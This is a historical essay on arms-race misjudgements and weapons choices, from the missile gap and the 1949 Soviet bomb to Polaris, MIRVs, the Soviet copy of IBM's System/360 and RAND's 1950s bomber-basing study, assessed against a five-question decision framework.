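Judged by the five questions, the intelligence agencies handled the missile gap fairly well. They spent heavily on new evidence, compared several possible Soviet programmes, printed 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate, and revised their forecast when the evidence changed. Officials handled the weapons programme less well. They never entirely settled whether the aim was to match Soviet missiles or to make sure that enough American weapons survived an attack, and these aims can require very different forces. Bird and Bird say the new estimates helped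 the government plan its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, but Belfield notes that the American ICBM build-up did not slow down. The United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The US government also used the information publicly. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also describes the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of the Soviet response. But the speech cannot have caused the test, because Khrushchev had already announced it on 17 October.

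### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield says its leaders built it at least partly because they thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. The United States had in fact shut down its programme after Nixon decided in 1969 to end it. Soviet officials had some excuse for doubting this, because the treaty provided for no inspections, but their own government had long resisted letting inspectors in.

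Suspicion that the Americans were cheating would not have been enough to justify the programme. As in the American case, germ weapons added very little to the protection that a nuclear arsenal already gave. Suppose the programme cost 2, serious harm would mean a loss of 100, and germ weapons reduced the chance of that harm by 2 percentage points if the Americans were cheating. The programme would then break even only if American cheating were certain, even without counting any harm from being caught.

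This makes it doubtful that a false belief about the Americans was the main cause. In replies to readers of his essay, Belfield offers another explanation, that the many Soviet laboratories, officials and officers that depended on the programme lobbied for it. This fits the organisational model well. Both explanations can be true, because people who want to keep their laboratories open are likely to believe reports that the enemy is still running similar ones. Historians have far fewer records of this decision than of the American estimates, so it is hard to say whether anyone in Moscow compared alternatives or argued for keeping the treaty. Nobody seems to have revised the programme when no American arsenal appeared.

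### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Governments have also badly underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had predicted the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

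The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated that forecast five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

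Steury attributes much of the error to analysts underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore, which could contain 50% uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. Analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a quick programme. They did not know about deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

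But they had a strong clue. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 American analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large reactors. But they still trusted the old survey, which the shipments should have made them doubt, and decided that the Soviets could not be building the reactors because they lacked the ore.

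The detection of the test went much better. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust, which scientists traced to a Soviet explosion. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes, so the Air Force deserves credit for taking this one seriously. But on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the episode, says the analysts had become detached from the scientific intelligence work. An organisational model explains this better than treating the United States as a single agent, because one part of the government already had the evidence that another part needed.

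On the five questions, the analysts had a clear aim and collected useful evidence, but they weighed it badly and did not seriously consider that the uranium surveys might be wrong. A British committee made the same assumption about uranium, but its estimate of a Soviet bomb by January 1951 was closer to the actual date. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told Congress that the analysts' error was only a few months. That was the gap from the earliest date they thought possible, whereas the gap from the date they thought most probable was almost four years.

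The Soviets misread the Americans as well. They kept the test secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work, not knowing that the Americans could detect an explosion. The test helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in American military spending. Underestimating a rival can therefore also intensify an arms race, if the surprise makes a government overreact.

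American intelligence may also have misjudged the next Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA tracked Soviet production of heavy water, which can be used to make plutonium, without knowing that the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor instead. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

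### What governments have read correctly

Sputnik shocked the American public but did not surprise President Eisenhower much. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* shows that the CIA had kept him informed about the Soviet programme. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled in 2000 that Eisenhower said he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more. Goodpaster was speaking more than 40 years later, and the article appeared in the CIA's own journal, so this is not the most impartial evidence, but the CIA did warn Eisenhower.

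Even during the missile gap, analysts got some things right. The outside panel that met in 1959 correctly estimated the weight of the first Soviet ICBM and its warhead, although no American had seen one. In September 1961, new evidence strongly supported the agencies' existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, but showed that their estimate of ICBMs was badly wrong. Analysts could track a missile's test flights to work out what it could do, but they had much more trouble estimating how many the Soviets meant to build, because that depended on a decision made in private.

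For both the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and the missile gap, analysts also relied on American experience where they lacked evidence. They based their estimates of the bomb's date on the Manhattan Project's timetable, adding time for poor uranium. They used American methods of production and deployment to judge what a Soviet missile force would require. Relying on American experience made the Soviets look slow on the bomb but helped make them look fast on missiles, so a forecaster cannot correct for it by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

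Nobody knows whether overestimates have been more common. Readers of Belfield's essay accused him of hindsight and of choosing cases that suited his argument. He replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not as proof of a pattern, and accepted that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible at the time. The evidence supports this claim, which is much weaker than the one the essay's title suggests.

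### Whether the races only brought dangers forward

Belfield says the main effect of the mistaken races was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953, his successor might have been more willing to accept international control.

The argument is stronger for the atomic bomb. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all looked at the cost during the war, and none launched a programme on the American scale. Persuading Roosevelt took two years. In peacetime, Congress might well have refused to spend so much on a weapon nobody had shown to work.

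However, the estimate of a decade seems too confident. Physicists in several countries already understood the basic idea, and a government might have found the money once the Cold War began. Belfield also says that the Soviets caught up in four years only because of immense espionage. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, says spying saved them a year or two. Steury adds that simply knowing that a bomb would work gave the Soviets an enormous advantage. They would not have known this without an American test. So the Manhattan Project probably brought the Soviet bomb forward, but nobody can say by how long. It also gave the United States a weapon that it used against Japan, and historians still disagree about whether that shortened the war.

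The case is weaker for missiles, because fear of a missile gap cannot have started the American programme. The United States tried to launch an ICBM on 11 June 1957, before the successful Soviet test and months before the Gaither report. The fear probably made the programme larger and faster. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

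Belfield also says the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. But according to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to build few of the first, clumsy missiles while urgently developing better ones. The Soviets had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later, and in 1963 American analysts counted about 220 finished or under construction. The Americans were wrong about when the Soviet force would arrive and how large it would be, but they were right that Moscow wanted one. Since work on the better missiles had started before the United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, the American build-up probably did not cause the Soviet one, though it may well have made it larger.

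Belfield's claim that stopping a race is probably harder than not starting one is better supported. Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had gone, and the Americans kept adding missiles after the gap had closed. In each case the government learned that its original reason was false while it still had time to reconsider. But by then the project served other purposes, and many people's work depended on it.

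## Whether governments have chosen well among technologies

A government that has judged its rival correctly can still choose the wrong technology. It may pick a weapon that does little damage for its cost, or one that works only if the rival doesn't respond. The six cases here come from imperial Germany, Nazi Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Germany's battle fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897. With Kaiser Wilhelm II's support, he persuaded the German parliament to pass navy laws in 1898 and 1900, the second of which called for 38 battleships. The laws fixed the number of ships and the dates for replacing them, so later parliaments could not easily stop the construction.

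Tirpitz's plan, which Mearsheimer and Rosato count among their four failures, called for a fleet so strong that Britain, even after beating it, would be too weak to face France and Russia. Tirpitz thought two German battleships for every three British ones would be enough. He considered that Britain might attack the German fleet before it was ready, but gave much less thought to the chance that Britain would settle its quarrels with France and Russia or build more ships. Britain did both. It reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, brought battleships home from distant stations, and in 1906 launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete and forced Germany to build much more expensive ones.

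In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany had planned, and would build two for every one that Germany added. If Germany had ten ships, Britain would have 16, so the German fleet would be 63% the size of the British one, slightly below Tirpitz's target of 67%. If Germany added four more, Britain would add eight, and the ratio would fall to 14 against 24, or 58%, so extra spending would have left Germany relatively weaker.

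Some German officers instead wanted cruisers to raid merchant ships, and Vice-Admiral Karl Galster argued before the war for submarines and torpedo boats. Tirpitz stopped one advocate of cruisers, Curt von Maltzahn, from publishing his views. Submarines were still primitive in 1900, so passing over them then was no great mistake. Continuing to build battleships after 1907 is harder to excuse, because by then France and Russia were no longer likely to attack a weakened Britain.

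By 1911 the German navy was getting roughly half as much money as the army. The government put the army first again from 1912. The fleet spent most of the First World War in port. At Jutland in 1916 it sank more ships than it lost but did not break the British blockade, and Germany's submarines did far more damage to British trade.

### The V-2

The V-2, the first ballistic missile, began as a substitute for heavy artillery. In 1936 the commander of the German army, Werner von Fritsch, approved a rocket that would carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometres, twice the range and a hundred times the payload of the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918. Neufeld shows in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* that the army then made the main decisions by itself. The missile did not fly until 1942, but the army's next commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, ordered a factory for it in 1938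 and gave the project urgent priority in September 1939, both times without asking Hitler.

Hitler was at first one of the doubters. In November 1939 he cut the project's steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000, and he objected to building a factory for an untested weapon. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, later blamed Hitler's doubts for a long delay. Neufeld, who thinks the objection was reasonable, estimates that the fights over priority delayed the project by only a few months, and that the difficulty of the technology caused most of the delay.

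Secrecy shielded the project from most critics. Dornberger (1963) recalled that hardly anyone, even among the regime's top officials, knew of it before the spring of 1943. He told those who did know that Germany was in a missile race with other countries, including the United States, though he had no good intelligence to support this. He also changed the missile's stated purpose. In early 1940 its targets were warehouses, airfields and railway yards. By June 1941, after the air force had suffered heavy losses over Britain, he was proposing it as a replacement for bombers in attacks on London.

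Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on all of this. After the steel cut, the army planned to make 500 missiles a year, which could carry at most 500 tons of explosive, but Dornberger still called the missile a "perhaps decisive weapon". The later target of 5,000 a year came to less than 14 tons a day, whereas British bombers dropped about 2,300 tons on Hamburg in a single night in July 1943. Hitler came closer to seeing the problem than the engineers. In August 1941 he said that a few thousand missiles a year would be pointless and asked for hundreds of thousands. The planners worked out that this would take Germany's entire aircraft industry and settled on 5,000 without telling him.

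In March 1942 the air force asked for a study of the missile's value, but Hitler refused. The air force then began its own long-range weapon, the V-1, a simple jet-powered flying bomb. In May 1943 a commission compared the two weapons and recommended both.

Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2 and launched about 3,000 of them at London and Antwerp, or nearly 700,000 marks each. Thousands of prisoners died in the underground factory that made the missiles. The V-2 had little effect on the war, though Neufeld suggests it may have shortened the war in the Allies' favour by wasting German resources.

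### The American hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, a group that included the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. This weapon, then called the Super, would use a fission bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion. According to the Nuclear Museum, an earlier review had found the idea workable but had not estimated its cost or how long it would take.

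The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and said it could not give "anything like a cost estimate". It was also unsure whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs.

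This doubt follows from the physics of blast. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy $Y$:

$$A \propto Y^{2/3}$$

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore destroys about 100 times the area, which matches the committee's figures. The same energy split among 1,000 smaller bombs would destroy ten times as much area, but delivering them would take many more aircraft.

All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them wanted an unqualified promise not to build the weapon, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, America's stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, since the United States could probably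 detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Instead of the Super, the committee recommended producing more fission material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use.

Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviets would eventually succeed, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) said in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that it could not finally resolve the question itself. President Truman approved the programme on 31 January 1950, after a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. No one knew then whether the bomb would work, and in August 1950 it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense, according to Los Alamos's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950).

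Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1951, and Oppenheimer then changed his mind. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build one. The first test, on 1 November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1953 that used some fusion but was far less powerful. They first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

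The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes that the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway and that their 1953 test would have set off an American crash programme. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets test a hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did, and the Americans test one between September 1955 and April 1956, which would have put the United States at most about five months behind. The United States would also have had a fission bomb, tested in November 1952, with the energy of 500,000 tons of TNT. By the blast formula, seven or eight of those would have destroyed as much as one 10-million-ton bomb. York thinks it more likely that the Soviets would not have succeeded until 1957 or 1958, because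 no American test would have shown them that a better design existed.

York's dates depend on knowledge that nobody had in 1950. Without that knowledge, the committee argued that existing bombs would deter an attack whoever built the Super first, which was reasonable provided enough American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Its hope of setting an example through restraint was weaker. York notes that the two countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, and he gives restraint much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement. If that chance was 10% and the chance of a dangerous Soviet lead was 2%, restraint would still have been the better choice unless, as supporters of the Super believed, such a lead would have done more than five times as much harm as an agreement would have done good.

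Truman heard strong dissent and had an honest technical estimate. The main failing was that the government did not put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Moscow, which it could have done while research continued. In 1952 a panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test to allow for an agreement, but the government went ahead on schedule.

### Polaris

The Polaris programme set out to build a missile that could be launched from a submerged submarine and fly more than a thousand miles. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky 1972) recounts that many people thought this unachievable when the Navy first proposed it. The purpose of Polaris was to survive a surprise attack and strike back, which it could do because submarines at sea are very hard to find.

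The Navy began in 1955 with Jupiter, a large liquid-fuelled missile it shared with the Army. Liquid fuel was dangerous on a submarine, and the missile was awkwardly big. When better solid fuel and the prospect of a lighter warhead made a small missile possible, the Navy dropped Jupiter for Polaris at the end of 1956. After Sputnik, it brought the first Polaris deployment forward by about three years, accepting a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500 and leaving the full range for later versions. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

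Many naval officers opposed the Polaris missile because they feared it would take money from the rest of the fleet. Their fear was reasonable. Sapolsky describes Polaris as one of the most costly programmes the federal government had ever undertaken, and the Navy eventually built 41 submarines for it. The Air Force objected that the early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet missile sites. This was correct, but a force meant for retaliation did not need to destroy those sites.

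A single organisation, the Special Projects Office under Admiral William Raborn, ran the Polaris programme from 1955 until the missile entered service (Pryce 2011, *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*). The office became famous for PERT, a computerised method of tracking thousands of tasks and predicting delays. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* presented PERT as a way to measure progress and test whether plans were realistic. Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the programme's technical success. Its reputation still helped the programme, and the office encouraged the myth that PERT had made Polaris work. Managers elsewhere copied the method because they believed this.

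Frequent flight tests exposed problems in the Polaris missile early. But in the 1960s, after warheads had been deployed, the weapons laboratories found that a faulty safety device would probably have stopped many of them from exploding. Polaris still looks like a good choice, but for a time it deterred the Soviet Union partly because neither side knew about the fault.

### Multiple warheads and the limit on missile defence

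In the mid-1960s the United States began developing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. Different people wanted them for different reasons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had capped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and MIRVs let the Air Force cover more targets without more missiles. They also offered a way to overwhelm the missile defence that the Soviets were building around Moscow, and a larger one that American analysts wrongly suspected they were building elsewhere.

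Critics in Congress and among scientists predicted that the Soviet Union would copy MIRVs and then threaten American missiles in their silos. Suppose one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads then have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses 200 missiles to destroy 91 of 100 enemy missiles, which is a bad trade. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 20. Both sides would therefore have more reason to strike first in a crisis. The Soviets also had larger missiles, which could carry more warheads.

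In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual freeze on new strategic weapons. That month American negotiators offered to ban MIRVs if Moscow allowed inspectors on its territory, which it had always refused. The Soviets offered to ban producing and deploying MIRVs but not testing them, which would have let them catch up. Each side could expect the other to reject its terms. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June, and the Soviets followed about five years later. In 1974 Henry Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs. By the late 1970s American officials were alarmed that Soviet MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman force.

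The debate over missile defence went better. McNamara argued in 1967 that the Soviets would answer a large American defence by adding warheads, and that both countries would spend more without being safer. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained publicly how cheap decoys could defeat such a defence. President Johnson nonetheless approved a small system aimed at China, and President Nixon turned it into Safeguard, which was meant to protect missile silos. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard.

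Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their own cities, but they changed their minds. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 agreement cut this to one site. Each side could check compliance by satellite because the large radars took years to build. The United States finished its one Safeguard site in 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational. The programme had cost roughly $6 billion. Safeguard was not worth having, even though Bell Laboratories, which was responsible for its research and development, may well have been right that it met its schedule and specifications with costs under control.

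The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It probably saved both countries a lot of money on defences that the other could have defeated. But it did not stop the number of warheads from growing, and the United States kept its MIRVs even though the treaty had removed one of the main arguments for them.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

By the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making about a dozen kinds of computer, and programs written for one often would not run on another. The president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, reported that the country was behind the United States by a factor of 22 in the number of computers produced and 65 in their power. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet officials wanted a similar family, which they called Ryad, or "row".

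In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended copying IBM's design so that Soviet computers could run IBM's software. The government issued a decree on computing on 30 December, and many Russian accounts blame it for ending Soviet computer design. A thesis by Cappiello, borrowing a historian's term, calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision. But Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) read the newly declassified text for *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* and found that it called for both, with factories continuing to make existing Soviet models while officials negotiated for foreign licences. Output of computing equipment was to rise from 432 million roubles in 1968 to 2,100 million in 1975.

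The institute that had designed the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer, was sceptical of IBM's System/360, and other designers also wanted to build on their own machines. The official in charge, M. K. Sulim, first hoped to work with French companies, but no partnership resulted. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer of the project, proposed switching to similar computers made by ICL in Britain and Siemens in Germany. These were easier to obtain, and their makers were willing to help. His opponents replied that much of the work on the IBM design was already done and that IBM had better software. In December a group of ministers and scientists decided to keep the IBM design, and Rameev and Sulim left.

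Two of the project's leaders, both defending their own work, later played down the disagreement. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that practically everyone involved supported the 1967 recommendation and nobody proposed an alternative. V. K. Levin says in the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the IBM and European designs were so alike that the choice hardly mattered, and that the foreign currency for European licences never arrived in time. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, conclude from declassified documents that ministries' narrow interests influenced the choice and that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists.

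Even so, some technical evidence supported the IBM design. Mathematicians at the Academy of Sciences found that programs for it needed between a third and two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on two Soviet machines. Dorodnitsyn reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of software was at about the American level of 1960, so access to IBM's programs was very valuable.

The first Ryad computer passed its tests in 1971, a year after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. By then several Eastern European countries had joined the project, and officials put its workforce at 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. The original plan had called for 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975. But Bodrova and colleagues report that by June 1969 officials were already complaining that the government had cut funding to little more than a third of what it had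 promised. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes a later hope of having 35,000 Ryad computers across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. An online forum post, *RYAD*, is weak evidence, but it says that factories delivered more than 15,000 in all, many of them unreliable.

Copying IBM meant always trailing it, as some critics complained. But an original Soviet design would probably have fallen behind too, because the country lacked the factories, money and trained staff that either approach needed. The government also made the project harder by letting military inspectors supervise it. According to Przhijalkovskiy, their requirements raised costs and slowed development, although the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of the computers.

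### The five questions applied

The table lists MIRV separately from the limit on missile defence because the United States handled them differently. The entries are rough judgements about the process, and a historian who knew the archives better might change several of them.

| | Clear aim? | Evidence weighed? | Alternatives compared? | Dissent heard? | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fleet | Partly | Poorly | Hardly | Little | Late |
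| V-2 | No | Poorly | Hardly | Little | No |
| Hydrogen bomb | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Polaris | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRV | No | Partly | Partly | Late | No |
| 1972 defence limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet computers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, then overruled | Little |

Polaris and the 1972 limit also turned out best for the governments that chose them. This is some evidence that a good decision process helps, though knowing that a decision turned out well makes it easy to rate the process too highly.

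### What separated the better choices from the worse

A defined task helped only if it was a military or economic task, not just an engineering one. The V-2 had a precise range and payload from the start, but its program had no estimate of how many missiles would change the course of a war, so Dornberger could keep finding new reasons to build it. Polaris was meant to survive an attack and hit back, so the Navy knew which faults mattered. It could accept poor accuracy in the first version, but not a fuel that might blow up the submarine.

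Quick tests had a similar limit. They helped Raborn's and von Braun's engineers fix their missiles, but a successful V-2 flight did not show whether the weapon was worth having. Tirpitz could not really test his fleet until war came. The only decisive test of the hydrogen bomb was the step its opponents wanted to avoid.

Putting one accountable office in charge made projects run better but did not make them wiser choices, because an office that exists to build something is badly placed to decide whether the country needs it. Polaris benefited from having such an office, and the Soviet computer project, divided among ministries, military inspectors and foreign partners, suffered without one. But Tirpitz and Dornberger also ran determined, capable offices, and these kept two poor projects going for years.

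The most useful of the four questions seems to be whether the choice depended on a rival's reply. The German fleet made sense only if Britain stayed on bad terms with France and Russia and did not build enough ships to counter it. MIRV gave the United States an advantage only until the Soviet Union copied it. Polaris did not depend on Soviet restraint, because building more missiles would not help Moscow find the submarines. The 1972 treaty covered the Soviet reply in its terms. The V-2 is the exception, because Britain could not shoot it down but it was still a waste, with a warhead too small to justify the price.

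These lessons are weakly supported because they come from a few famous cases. If three of six choices were good, an irrelevant feature present in three of the six would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the good ones exactly. With four such features, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 19%. None of the four features here matches perfectly, and the cases also differ in country, period and cost. Sapolsky was unsure how far the reasons for Polaris's success would apply elsewhere, according to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. The point about rivals' replies is better supported than the others, because it follows from the logic of competition as well as from the cases. A single case can also disprove a general rule, and Tirpitz's shows that authority and competence do not ensure a good choice, since his office had ample authority and delivered its ships.

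## Whether analytic institutions improved decisions

Ministers seldom have the time or technical knowledge to work out how a rival will respond to a new weapon. Since the Second World War, governments have therefore used analytic institutions, either inside government or under contract, to study technical and strategic choices. Their staff estimate costs, check whether a technology can work, play the part of the opponent and sometimes propose options that the armed forces had not considered.

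Good analysis doesn't help a government that ignores it, and it helps very little if the government had already decided to do what it recommends. To judge an institution's influence, a historian has to know what officials intended before they received the advice, what they did afterwards, and whether something else would have changed their minds anyway. The last is usually the hardest to establish.

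### RAND and the bomber bases

RAND began in 1945 as a research project for the American air force and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948, with the Air Force as its main client. According to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, RAND's supporters thought it had to stand apart from the Air Force's conventional wisdom, and the mathematician John Williams argued for hiring economists as well as engineers and physicists.

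RAND's first attempts at systems analysis, the comparison of whole weapon systems by cost and effect, went badly. Hounshell (1997) describes an early study meant to find the bomber force that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. It recommended a huge fleet of cheap, Second World War-type planes and ignored how little nuclear bomb material the United States had. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated it. A second large study, on air defence, also failed, and in 1951 RAND gave up trying to plan a whole air war and turned to narrower problems.

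In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the nuclear bomber force, should choose its overseas bases. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, gave the question to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had spent the previous few years trying to mass-produce prefabricated houses.

The Air Force's plan at the time depended on about 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers that could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Their bases in the United States were at least 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all of the combat-ready B-47 wings would therefore move to a network of about 70 bases overseas and fight from there.

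In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) expanded the question of where the bases should be to include what the bombers should do there. They assumed that the Soviet Union would attack Strategic Air Command (SAC) while SAC was attacking it. They compared the distances from each base to its targets, the best places to enter Soviet air defences, the source of supplies, and the bases from which Soviet bombers would come. Attacking from a base near the targets costs less, but the Soviet Union could also attack that base more easily.

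They then compared four ways of operating the same bombers. The cost figures below are their estimates for the later 1950s.

| Where the B-47s would operate from | Cost | Survival on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced bases overseas | Over 50% more per wing in peacetime than at home | Poor, and worse the more bombs the Soviets had |
| Overseas bases further back | High, because the planes also needed a lot of refuelling | Almost as poor |
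| The United States, refuelling only in the air | 3.2 times the cost of the system below for the same campaign | Good, if warning was adequate |
| The United States, landing overseas only to refuel | Lowest; a refuelling base added about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing | Good, if warning was adequate |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because tankers burn fuel and need other tankers as the distance grows. A B-47 system that reached 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one that reached 1,750, and one that reached 5,200 cost ten times as much. Moving the bases back a little was the worst option. It added most of the cost of long flights but hardly reduced the danger, because a single atomic bomb would destroy parked aircraft wherever they were.

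The estimates of survival mattered more. A surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers at their American bases if warning was inadequate, but less than 20% if crews had time to fly them away. If 1,600 bombers were at home, cutting losses from 80% to 20% would leave 1,280 bombers instead of 320. Better radar and faster evacuation could thus quadruple the surviving force without adding any bombers. Overseas, there would be too little warning to evacuate, since five-sixths of the planned bases lay within 100 miles of the sea.

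Wohlstetter and colleagues gave the overseas bases a fair test by also working out what would happen if the Air Force added more radar, fighters and blast shelters. The cost per bomber bought rose by 30%, but the cost per surviving bomber fell by 35%. Cost per surviving bomber is cost per bomber bought divided by the share that survive, so that share must have doubled (1.30 / 0.65 = 2). Even so, the improved system did worse than landing overseas only to refuel, and its gains depended on the Soviets not building many more bombs. Bombers that land only to refuel are hard to catch on the ground however many bombs the enemy has, because they spend just two or three hours there.

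### What the Air Force adopted

The Air Force moved towards the recommended system. Wohlstetter gave many briefings on the base study in 1953, and an Air Staff committee reviewed it that September. Hounshell says the study probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems study up to 1962. He also warns that its fame has distorted the history of RAND, most of whose work was quite different.

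How much of the change RAND caused is less clear. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves wrote in 1954 that the Air Force's plans already had many elements of the system they preferred and were moving closer to it. The heavy bombers were due to fly from home and only stage through foreign bases, and the Air Force had recently adopted the same idea for some of the B-47s. The Air Staff had heard the briefings by then, so RAND may have caused some of this movement. But the growth of the Soviet bomb stockpile was also pushing the Air Force to reconsider. RAND probably made the change faster and better thought out.

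The recommendations also suited the client. The Air Force could use the bases it had already negotiated for and keep all its bombers, and the study did not examine whether it had too many. One general still objected to Wohlstetter's views, arguing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* that American missiles on foreign bases would threaten the Soviet bloc so directly that Moscow would have to destroy them before starting an all-out war. Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that he considered such bases indispensable and had discussed only one of their uses.

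RAND's analysts revised their own advice quickly. Two months before the full base study came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman told their colleagues in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (February 1954) that none of the defences RAND was recommending would work against intercontinental missiles. RAND's follow-up for the Air Force, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), found that even the improved plans left the bombers open to a surprise attack. It recommended about fifty measures, including shelters for aircraft, more radar to the south and alternative airfields for use after an attack.

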